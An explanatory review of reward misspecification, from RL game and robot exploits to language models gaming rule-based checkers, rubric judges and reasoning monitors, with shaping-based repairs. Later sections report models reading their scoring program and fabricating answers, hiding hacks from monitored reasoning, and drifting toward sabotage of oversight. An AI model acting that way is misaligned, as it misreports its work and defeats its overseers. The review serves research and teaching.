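The fault lies in multiplying the terms, since each makes sense by itself. If they were added instead, reversing would earn −2. Replacing negative values with zero before multiplying would also work, because reversing would then earn nothing. According to the tutorial, driving in reverse may be acceptable here, because the robot still moves in the commanded direction. Reversing would matter more for a robot with a camera or bumper only at the front, like the robot vacuum in the tweet.

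The most closely measured recent game case is the 2026 Crafter agent that ended most of its episodes by walking into lava. Its reward list had no penalty for dying, whereas the Jetbots' list combined its entries with an unsuitable rule.

### A bug that no list would have covered

Sometimes the agent finds a behaviour that the designer had no reason to think possible. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies. They replaced the game's score with a reward for a "pacifist run", in which the plane survives as long as possible while shooting as little as possible.

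Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running. The stopped plane could survive without shooting, so these agents earned a high reward. Pan and colleagues could have penalized standing still once they knew about the bug, but a designer would be unlikely to think beforehand of penalizing a plane for stopping in mid-air.

The catalogue includes a second Q*bert case, also from 2018. After the program made a certain sequence of moves, the game did not advance to the next round, its platforms began to blink, and the program quickly gained almost a million points. The researchers didn't know why this happened.

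*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the reward is flawed from cases in which the environment has too few constraints. Designers generally have to rewrite the reward for the first kind and repair the environment for the second, though the distinction is fuzzy. The frozen plane is a borderline case, because either fixing the bug or rewarding distance flown would have removed the advantage of standing still.

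Such exploits are a problem if somebody wants the task done, but people who study learning algorithms may not mind them. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an Atari game is used to test whether an algorithm can find high scores, it doesn't matter that the algorithm uses a loophole.

They also argue that simulator bugs are relevant to the real world, which has no simulator, because the underlying problem is a false assumption about the environment. For example, a system that directs traffic might depend on routing software with security holes its designers never considered. This argument is reasonable, but a bug in a game is only indirect evidence of what an agent would do on a real road.

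In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) describe both kinds of failure as cases where the written reward is too high for something the agent can do. They say this happens because people misjudge how small rewards add up, as in the boat race, or which actions will earn the most, as when an agent exploits a bug. They judge that such over-optimistic rewards account for most of the cases Krakovna has collected.

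### Nine faulty rewards and agents of different sizes

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues suggested that even slight faults in a reward could matter more as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. Pan and colleagues tested this idea with nine faulty rewards in four simulators. One was Riverraid, and the others simulated a highway with some self-driving cars, a city responding to COVID-19, and insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes.

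For each reward, they trained neural networks of different sizes, with the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then scored the resulting policies on the task metric, which they call the true reward. The table shows whether larger networks did worse on it:

| Simulator | Fault in the written reward | Worse on the task metric? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
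| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
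| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Five of the nine rewards led larger networks to do worse. The cause was wrong weights in one of the four rewards with that flaw, and measuring the wrong things in three of the four with that one. The fifth reward counted speed in only one place. This suggests that a missing or substituted quantity is more dangerous than a poor weight, but nine hand-picked rewards are too few to establish a rule.

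The clearest example of a sudden change, or *phase transition*, is in the traffic simulator. Cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway, and the written reward is the average speed of all the cars. Policies from smaller networks let the self-driving car merge, which slows the other cars slightly, while those from larger networks stop it on the ramp.

Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 20 m/s and one is waiting to join. If merging slows everyone to 18 m/s, the average speed is 18 m/s. If the waiting car stays where it is, the average is 20 × 20/21, or about 19 m/s. Blocking the ramp therefore gives a higher reward whenever merging would slow the traffic by more than about 1 m/s. But the people in the waiting car never arrive, so blocking scores very badly on the task metric.

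In the COVID-19 simulator, the policy decides each day whether to tighten, relax or maintain restrictions. The larger network's policy tightened them earlier than the smaller one's, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. But it imposed strict rules while there were few visible signs of infection, which could provoke public unrest. The written reward didn't account for such political consequences.

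Whether this policy is a failure depends on how much political cost should matter. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would prefer the larger network's policy. Judging the diabetes simulator's results similarly depends on how much the cost of treatment should matter, because larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues consider the cost to a patient with little money, counting $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall.

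Network size isn't the only measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues also varied three others:

- In Riverraid, longer training on the reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement at first improved the task metric and then made it worse.
- In the traffic simulator, letting the cars control their acceleration more precisely left the written reward about the same but lowered the task metric.
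- In the COVID-19 simulator, more testing, which gave the policy better information, slightly lowered the task metric.

The Riverraid result shows that a reward can look harmless when only network size varies and still cause trouble with longer training.

To check whether these rewards were bad measures of success, Pan and colleagues compared the written reward with the task metric over 30 runs of each policy they examined. The two were positively correlated in most cases, including several in which the agent ended up doing worse. The correlation was usually stronger early in training than at the end.

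In ordinary traffic, higher average speed tends to go with shorter journeys, so a designer who checked the reward on such traffic would find that it worked well. But an agent that maximises the reward can move to situations where this connection no longer holds. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation only in the merging task with average speed as the reward.

Sudden changes are hard to predict from earlier results, so the researchers also tested whether a program could detect bad policies without access to the task metric. The program compared each new policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. Every version of the program had at least one task on which it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 50%. These percentages are rough because the tests used only 10 to 23 policies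 per task.

### Later work on the trend

Later researchers have used the same simulators mainly to develop remedies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes the traffic, COVID-19 and diabetes tasks among its five test environments. In all five, the written reward correlated with the task metric under a sensible starting policy, but maximising the written reward led to reward hacking. This supports the finding that a good correlation in ordinary behaviour offers little protection against reward hacking.

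Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also use these tasks, but to test a method for repairing rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses one network size for each task, with four layers of 512 units for traffic and two layers of 128 for COVID-19. These experiments confirm that the faulty rewards cause problems, but they aren't designed to find the network size at which behaviour changes, so they don't settle whether larger agents do worse.

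The 2026 paper also trains the diabetes agent on a reward that counts only the patient's expected cost. Pan and colleagues had used cost as the task metric and health risk as the faulty reward. The same simulator can therefore produce "reward hacking" in either direction, depending on which quantity researchers treat as the real goal.

*SimHack* (2026) finds that, in language models that write code, the initial rate of hacking isn't enough to predict when hacking will become dominant. However, a simple simulation based on a few earlier training runs predicts this with reasonable accuracy, even after a change in model size. Someone who has already observed similar sudden changes may therefore be able to predict a new one, though these language models are very different from the cars on the highway.

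### What the public catalogue can and cannot show

Krakovna's catalogue is a public spreadsheet. Anyone can propose a case through an online form, and she decides whether it fits the definition, excluding behaviour that is merely surprising or poor. The catalogue started in April 2018 with 30 cases and had around 60 by 2020. An archived copy that includes a case from 2021 has 62.

The spreadsheet records what happened in each of the 62 cases, who reported it and where. It doesn't record how many agents the researchers trained or how many behaved as intended, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

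Counting cases would also be misleading because some sources appear several times. Three entries come from creatures Karl Sims evolved in 1994, and three from a single program that played Nintendo games. About 25 of the 62 entries involve evolution or similar methods instead of reinforcement learning. These entries show what behaviour a faulty score can favour, but not how often a reinforcement learner would find that behaviour.

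However, the catalogue omits many failures. Popov and colleagues list three, and only the flipped brick has an entry. Designers who quickly notice and correct a faulty reward have little reason to publish it. Pan and colleagues' five failures out of nine don't provide a general failure rate either, because they deliberately made all nine rewards faulty.

The catalogue has other weak sources besides the tweet about the robot vacuum. A story about an image classifier that identified pictures by how long they took to load from a hard drive comes from a comment in an online forum. Another, about a creature that escaped through the ceiling of its simulated world, comes from a YouTube video. A video can show what a program did, but viewers without the code have to trust the maker's account of what the program was rewarded for.

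At least one entry may not belong in the catalogue. It describes computer-controlled ships in the game Elite Dangerous that acquired extremely powerful weapons. According to the news report cited in the entry, the apparent cause was a networking fault that mixed up the properties of different weapons. Nothing in the entry suggests that the ships were maximising a score.

Details can also change when a case is retold. In the catalogue, the bicycle circles its goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that it circled its starting point. Another entry describes an agent that exploited a flaw in Montezuma's Revenge to make a key reappear, but adds that this may be an intentional feature of the game.

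## Do rule-based rewards for language models fail in the same ways?

Since 2025, many developers have trained language models with reward lists about as short as the corridor robot's. A program checks whether an answer is correct and properly laid out, and the resulting score is the reward. Like the robots' lists, these lists mainly fail by omitting things people care about and by rewarding conditions that are easier to meet than the goal. But a language model already knows a lot when this training starts, including about tests and cheating, so it may look for exploits even where none exist.

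### A list with two rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek described an early model of this kind, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). On problems in mathematics, programming and logic, the model's reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

- an *accuracy reward* for a correct final answer
- a *format reward* for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags

The model must put its answer to a maths problem in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program can compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a program runs the model's code on tests. In the terms used for robots, the state is the question plus the text so far, and each action adds a little more text. Every action before the last earns the default reward of zero.

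For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and the training program rescales the rewards within this group, as many training methods for language models do. Answers whose rescaled reward, A, is positive become more likely, and those with a negative A become less likely. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct, each earning 1 more than a wrong answer. Each correct answer gets an A of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The format reward has no effect because every answer earned it.

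During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also learned to check its work and try other approaches, although neither behaviour was on the list of rewarded cases.

DeepSeek deliberately kept the list short. It avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning because it had seen models exploit such learned rewards in large-scale training. But the list didn't include readability, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. As with the vase, the omission meant that mixed-language reasoning earned the same reward as reasoning in one language.

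For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, which DeepSeek accepted because people prefer readable reasoning. For general questions without a checkable answer, it used learned rewards after all, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

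### Patching the list in Logic-RL

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model has to work out from the inhabitants' statements who is a knight and who is a knave. A program generates each puzzle so that it has exactly one solution, which makes answers easy to check.

The list gives 1 point for the right format and −1 for the wrong one. The answer then earns 2 if it is completely correct, −1.5 if part of it is wrong, and −2 if it is missing or the program can't read it. Adding the two scores gives these totals, assuming that an answer in the wrong format counts as unreadable:

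| Output | Format score | Answer score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right format, correct answer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right format, wrong answer | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Right format, missing or unreadable answer | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong format | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Under this list, a blind guess earns more on average than admitting ignorance. A puzzle with three inhabitants has eight possible answers, so a blind guess earns an average answer score of (2 − 7 × 1.5)/8, or about −1.06. A model that gives no answer because it doesn't know earns −2.

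Xie and colleagues arrived at the final rules by watching the model's outputs and repairing the list whenever they noticed a problem. They describe seven problems with the early versions and give three rules as examples of their repairs. They don't match each rule to a problem, but the table shows which rule would plausibly catch which behaviour:

| What the model did | Rule that would catch it |
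|---|---|
| Answered without a reasoning section | Each tag must appear exactly once, in the right order |
| Returned to reasoning after giving an answer | Same |
| Guessed repeatedly without proper reasoning | The reasoning section must contain genuine reasoning |
| Repeated the question or wrote filler such as "thinking process here" | Same |
| Put its reasoning in the answer section | The conclusion must be readable and easy to extract |
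| Added irrelevant nonsense to the answer | Same |
| Arranged a correct answer so that the program couldn't extract it | Same |

A program can easily count tags and check their order, but it is much harder to write a rule that tests whether reasoning is genuine. A pattern search can reject known filler phrases, but the model may find new ones. The last behaviour in the table is different, because the model gains nothing from a correct answer that the program can't extract.

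Xie and colleagues call the final reward system "nearly unhackable". The model's average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight inhabitants rose from 19% to 89%, and it also improved on maths competitions, so it learned more than how to satisfy the format rules. However, the researchers could only repair problems they noticed. Their rules also didn't specify which language to reason in, and Chinese words began to appear in the model's reasoning although all the training puzzles were in English.

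### Correct answers that score as wrong

In Logic-RL, a correct answer that the program can't read earns −1 in total, less than the −0.5 for a readable wrong answer. A list that rewards only the correct answers its checker recognises would give the unreadable answer the default value instead. Both cases resemble the robot vacuum's undetected rear collisions, because an entry can't apply to something the checker doesn't detect.

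*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) explains that the usual checkers for mathematics rely on many handwritten rules to decide when two answers are equivalent. Such a checker may reject a correct answer that expresses its units differently from the reference answer.

*TinyV* (2025) measured how often this happens with a checker called Prime Verifier on a large collection of maths problems. Of the answers the checker marked as wrong, 38.5% were correct. The main cause was ordinary language in either the model's answer or the reference answer.

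The 38.5% is a share of the answers the checker rejected, not of all correct answers. If the checker accepted 500 of 1,000 answers, and all 500 were correct, it would have wrongly rejected about 193 of the rest, or 28% of all the correct answers. If it accepted 900, it would have wrongly rejected only about 39, or 4% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers wrongly rejected therefore depends on how often the model succeeds, and is greatest on difficult problems.

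Suppose the checker misreads one of the four correct answers in the group of 16 above. The other three now get an A of 2.08, and the misread one gets −0.48, the same as the wrong answers. Training then makes a correct solution less likely. If the checker rejects all the correct answers to a question, the model learns nothing from it, just as when every answer really is wrong.

Mistakes of this kind slow learning down, but they don't reward wrong answers. At worst, the model learns to write answers in a style the checker can parse. A checker that accepts wrong answers is more dangerous, because the model can raise its reward by producing more of them.

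### Rubrics scored by another model

Many questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no single answer that a program can check. For these, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for the particular question. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

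(weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights),

where an undesirable criterion counts with the size of its weight, ignoring the minus sign.

A rubric's score is a weighted sum, so enough minor points can outweigh a serious fault, just as the reward for time in the kitchen could outweigh the reward for greeting a visitor. Suppose four criteria each require a particular piece of information and have weights of 3, 3, 2 and 1. A fifth, with a weight of 1, is met if the answer contains no false claims. A short, accurate answer with the first two pieces of information earns (3 + 3 + 1)/10 = 0.7. A longer answer with all four pieces and a false claim earns (3 + 3 + 2 + 1)/10 = 0.9.

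The judge adds another source of error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2026, treats the judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. The paper's examples of bias include favouring long answers, flattery, and answers that include claims of their own correctness. If training raises the bias part of the score instead of the quality part, the model is hacking the reward.

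Mahmoud and colleagues measured how reliable various judges were before training. They compared each judge with the majority view of three stronger models, using answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. The figures are percentages of all judgments:

| Judge | Medicine: undeserved credit | Medicine: credit wrongly withheld | Science: undeserved credit | Science: credit wrongly withheld |
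|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

Every judge wrongly gave credit more often than it wrongly withheld it, so most errors were the kind a model can exploit.

### What training does to a judge's errors

The researchers then trained a small language model with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they calculated how much of the model's newly gained credit, by criterion weight, all three stronger models rejected.

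With GPT-4o-mini, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These shares aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because they cover only new credit. But they show that a judge's error rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its error rate on answers from a model trained to score well with that judge.

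The result was similar on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at its last test.

When the medical experiment was repeated with models twice and about five times as large, they exploited the weaker judge to about the same extent. Pan and colleagues had found that larger networks sometimes did much worse, but the networks they compared differed in size by a factor of at least 100.

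The undeserved credit had three main causes, each behind roughly a third of 53,447 cases:

- The criterion had several parts, and the answer met only some of them.
- The judge read something into the answer that wasn't there.
- The answer was on the right topic but didn't make the exact point.

The stronger judge made these mistakes about a seventh as often, but in almost the same proportions, so training seems to have produced more of the same errors rather than new kinds of trick.

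### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Better judging doesn't help with things the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference models compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge against those of the original model. The reference models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

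On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. They also became much longer and contained more false claims.

The rubrics help explain this. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% was on criteria for avoiding faults or getting facts right. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

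Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or waste the reader's time. The result resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender, which improved the attributes in its objective while the others got worse. However, Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. They also ran each setting only once, and the judges without a rubric are also language models, which may have biases of their own.

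Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that the training score and the quality of the answers rise together at first and then diverge. Its method ignores a random subset of the criteria at each training step, and ignoring 30–50% worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a model might exploit a rubric and repairs the rubric before training.

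### Scoring the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating. Developers might also score this reasoning, deducting points when a model mentions a shortcut.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes evidence on this from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the language model of that name. Google analysed an existing small run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate how training affects written reasoning. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

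Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the training by the model's wording would have thought it had worked, even though the model was hacking more often and hiding more of its hacks.

The fault resembles the one in the reward for lifting a Lego brick, because avoiding certain words is probably easier than avoiding shortcuts. In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout training. This suggests direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change in wording.

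### Models that look for the scoring rule

The corridor robot can discover its reward list only by acting and receiving rewards, whereas a language model can sometimes read the list. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models several tasks stored in files, one of which was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, found the empty file and read the program that would score its work. The program checked only whether each answer was in the right format, so the model made up a summary of the missing article.

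This was one of eight situations in which the researchers tested whether models would exploit a scoring rule. In others, a model could record invalid sales to reach its quota, or write code that passed a faulty test. Every leading model they tested exploited the rule at least sometimes in most of the situations.

They also compared four pairs of models, one from before and one from after reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding. In every pair, the later model exploited the scoring rule more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding situations and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models weren't capable enough to carry out the exploits.

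Such figures vary widely from test to test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model trained on the two-part list, did so in 13.9%, about 23 times as often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 and found an increase of only 56%. The two comparisons used different tasks and different trained models, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining rates from different benchmarks.

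Later tests suggest the problem persisted. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents had hacked the reward in 57.1% of runs. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. The figure doesn't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an easy shortcut may not be available.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether coding models look for a shortcut when there is none. The models had to plan repairs to large open-source programs in an isolated environment from which Gui had removed every trace of the official solution. Nearly all the models still searched for it at some point, mostly on hard tasks. Some did so even after recognising that they were probably being tested. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only suspicious-looking search was reasonable for the task.

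A model trained only in this environment would have no reason to search, because searching never earned a reward. Gui concludes that the models picked up the habit in earlier training, where the answers had leaked. This is plausible, but the study didn't examine the models' training. Some of the searches could also have been ordinary engineering work.

Telling a language model what the designer wants can help, an option that doesn't exist for a robot that only receives numbers. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly forbade the exploit, almost every model used it less. When models were told to skip tasks they couldn't do, the rate of made-up answers to the empty file fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, at 7%. This instruction covers the case that Logic-RL's list handles badly, because it gives the model an acceptable alternative to guessing.

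A designer can only forbid an exploit they know about. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt about the validity of results reduced hacking by only 6.2 percentage points.

### From one exploit to other conduct

List B could teach the corridor robot only to bump into walls. A language model uses the same network for everything it does, so rewarding one exploit can change its behaviour elsewhere. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite evidence, including Anthropic's November 2025 study *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, that rewards models can exploit may make them more likely to sabotage code and human oversight, fake agreement with their trainers' aims, and use tools deceptively.

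*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) follows the Anthropic study in giving models information about the checker in two ways. Either the instructions describe the checker's weaknesses, or the model learns facts about the testing environment from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning begins. A lenient checker then supplies the reward, while a strict one checks the same solutions without affecting training. If 80% of solutions passed the lenient checker and 50% passed the strict one, the 30-point difference would be the part of the apparent success to distrust.

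*supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Training on examples of hacks that did minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking on tasks involving serious harm from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for hacking to generalise. The models also learned from examples of hacking rather than from a faulty reward.

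The link may extend to behaviour that earns no reward. *why do models task game* reports that models which cheat more on long tasks also tend to make up plausible answers to impossible questions more often, such as questions about a software tool that doesn't exist. But this is a correlation across models, and a common cause, such as their developers' priorities, could explain it.

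## Can a faulty list be found and repaired, and what can no list express?

Designers usually discover a fault in a reward list by training an agent and watching it misbehave. They can find many faults earlier with a little arithmetic, and there is a way to add hints to a list without changing which policy is best. But some tasks can't be written as a list over current states and actions, because the right reward depends on what happened before.

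### Checks before training

The most thorough check is to solve a small version of the task exactly and compare the best policy with the intended one, as Booth and colleagues did with the experts' lists. For the corridor robot, only the distance to the wall in front matters, and it ranges from zero to five moves. Six distances and three actions make 3⁶ = 729 policies, so a program can try them all. Without training anything, the designer would learn that the best policy under List B shuttles back and forth, driving forward whenever the reading is clear and backing off at every contact.

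Testing a list in one layout isn't enough, because the same list can fail in another. Suppose the designer lowers the reward for backing away in List B from 1 to 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.59. The list then passes in the five-move corridor, where patrolling returns 7.87 and shuttling returns 7.37, but it fails in a three-move corridor, where patrolling returns 7.09 and shuttling still returns 7.37.

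Sometimes no single list of rewards works in every environment. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that suits them all. They also give an algorithm that finds a shared reward function, if one exists, for environments with the same states and actions.

Many tasks are too large to solve exactly. The designer can then write down a few good and bad runs and add up their rewards, much as Knox and colleagues compared a crashed car with a parked one. These are the totals for twelve moves of the corridor robot, without discounting:

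| Run, starting from contact | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 10 | 10 |
| Shuttles against the wall | 6 | 12 |
| Keeps pushing at the wall | −12 | −12 |

The second row shows that List B is faulty. The runs have to be long enough, though. If backing away earns 0.5, shuttling earns 1.5 and patrolling earns 1 after two moves, but after twelve moves shuttling has earned 9 and patrolling 10. The check also catches only bad behaviour that somebody thinks to test, so it would probably have missed the frozen plane in Riverraid.

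### Hints that cancel out

List B went wrong because the designer added a hint to a list that already worked. *Potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is a safe way to add one. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

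The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over a run of T steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Without discounting, a loop therefore adds zero, however often the agent repeats it. With discounting, a single lap leaves a remainder, but over an endless run the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero, so the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

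So shaping changes the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, and the best policy stays best. The lecture slides by Klassen set out the proof for Q-values. The values of the best policy satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

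This is the first equation again, with R + F in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q. The values under the shaped reward are therefore the old ones minus Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

If the task has an end, the potential must be zero in every terminal state. Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) can make one ending more attractive than another, or reward the agent for ending earlier or later.

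Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any other kind of change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A different kind of hint may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check that it is.

### Repairing List B

To encourage the robot to leave the wall without rewarding collisions, we can delete the entry for backing away, which restores List A, and give the reading *clear* a potential of 1 and the reading *contact* a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra rewards are:

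| Change in the reading | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Contact to clear | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Clear to clear | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Clear to contact | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Contact to contact | 0 |

A patrolling robot now earns 0.9 for turning round, 0.9 for each of the next four moves, and 0 for the move that brings it into contact with the other wall, for a return of 7.87. A shuttling robot earns 0.9 for backing off and 0 for driving forward again, for a return of 4.74. Both returns are the same as under List A. The robot still gets an immediate reward for leaving the wall, but going back brings a penalty of 1 a move later, which discounting makes equal to the 0.9 it gained.

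A better potential would also rank turning round above backing off. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the best return the robot can get from each state. With that potential, turning round at the wall earns 0, backing off earns −0.59 and pushing earns −1.79, so the robot could choose correctly without looking ahead. But a designer who knew all those returns would already have solved the task.

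In practice, designers have to estimate a good potential. Ng, Harada and Russell tested one grid world in which each move earned a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time, and in a random direction otherwise. They set each square's potential to minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total reward expected on the way there.

A bad potential does limited damage. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose Q-table is initialized with the potentials. A potential is therefore a first guess that experience can correct. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible guess can still slow learning and waste exploration.

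### What shaping can't repair

Potential-based shaping leaves a list's best policy unchanged, even if that policy is wrong. If the designer left the faulty entry in List B and added the same potentials, patrolling would still return 7.87 and shuttling 10. In the boat race, the points for hitting targets were the underlying reward, so no potential could have made finishing the race the better choice.

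The guarantee also doesn't cover which policy the agent will find. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, observes that most successes in robotics have relied on simpler, direct hints that lack the guarantee, so engineers evidently find those hints useful enough to accept the risk.

Potentials can also make a list harder to read, since they may attach a number to every move. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) looks for rewards that leave the best policy unchanged, speed up learning and have few non-zero entries. The method assumes an expert who already knows the best policy and its returns, so it suits a teacher better than a designer who is still looking for a solution.

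### Inferring the numbers from demonstrations

Designers often know which events matter but not how many points to give each. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021), designers write the reward as a short program with the numbers left blank, and a learning algorithm infers the numbers from expert demonstrations.

In the simplest task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The program has blanks for each of these events and for mistakes such as dropping the key before using it. Badly chosen numbers would recreate the fault in List B. If the agent gained 2 for picking up the key and lost 1 for dropping it, it would gain 1 each time it did both, and could keep doing so instead of opening the door. The designer can therefore add constraints, for example that no event earns more than reaching the goal.

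The algorithm then repeats a cycle:

1. It trains the agent with the most plausible numbers so far.
2. It trains a neural network to distinguish the agent's runs from the expert's.
3. It shifts the numbers so that the runs they favour are harder for the network to tell from the expert's.

With ten demonstrations, agents needed less experience to learn the key-and-door task than with the standard reward, which is given only at the goal. Two established methods that learn from demonstrations without such a program scored close to zero. A single demonstration was enough, and the inferred numbers also worked in a larger version of the task. In a harder maze with locked and blocked rooms, six demonstrations did about as well as ten, but performance dropped sharply with fewer than six.

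Zhou and Li also tried random numbers that satisfied the constraints. In the key-and-door task, these beat the standard reward but did worse than the inferred numbers. In a task with several rooms, agents with random numbers needed even more experience than agents with the standard reward, and in the maze their performance tended to decline during training. Sensible constraints were therefore not enough to determine good numbers.

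These tasks came with a standard reward that already expressed the goal, so the results mainly show faster learning. They don't show that the method would recover an intention nobody had managed to write down. Someone still has to name the relevant events, and the program can't reward or penalise an event it leaves out. Inverse reward design has a similar limit, since its inferences cover only the features somebody has supplied.

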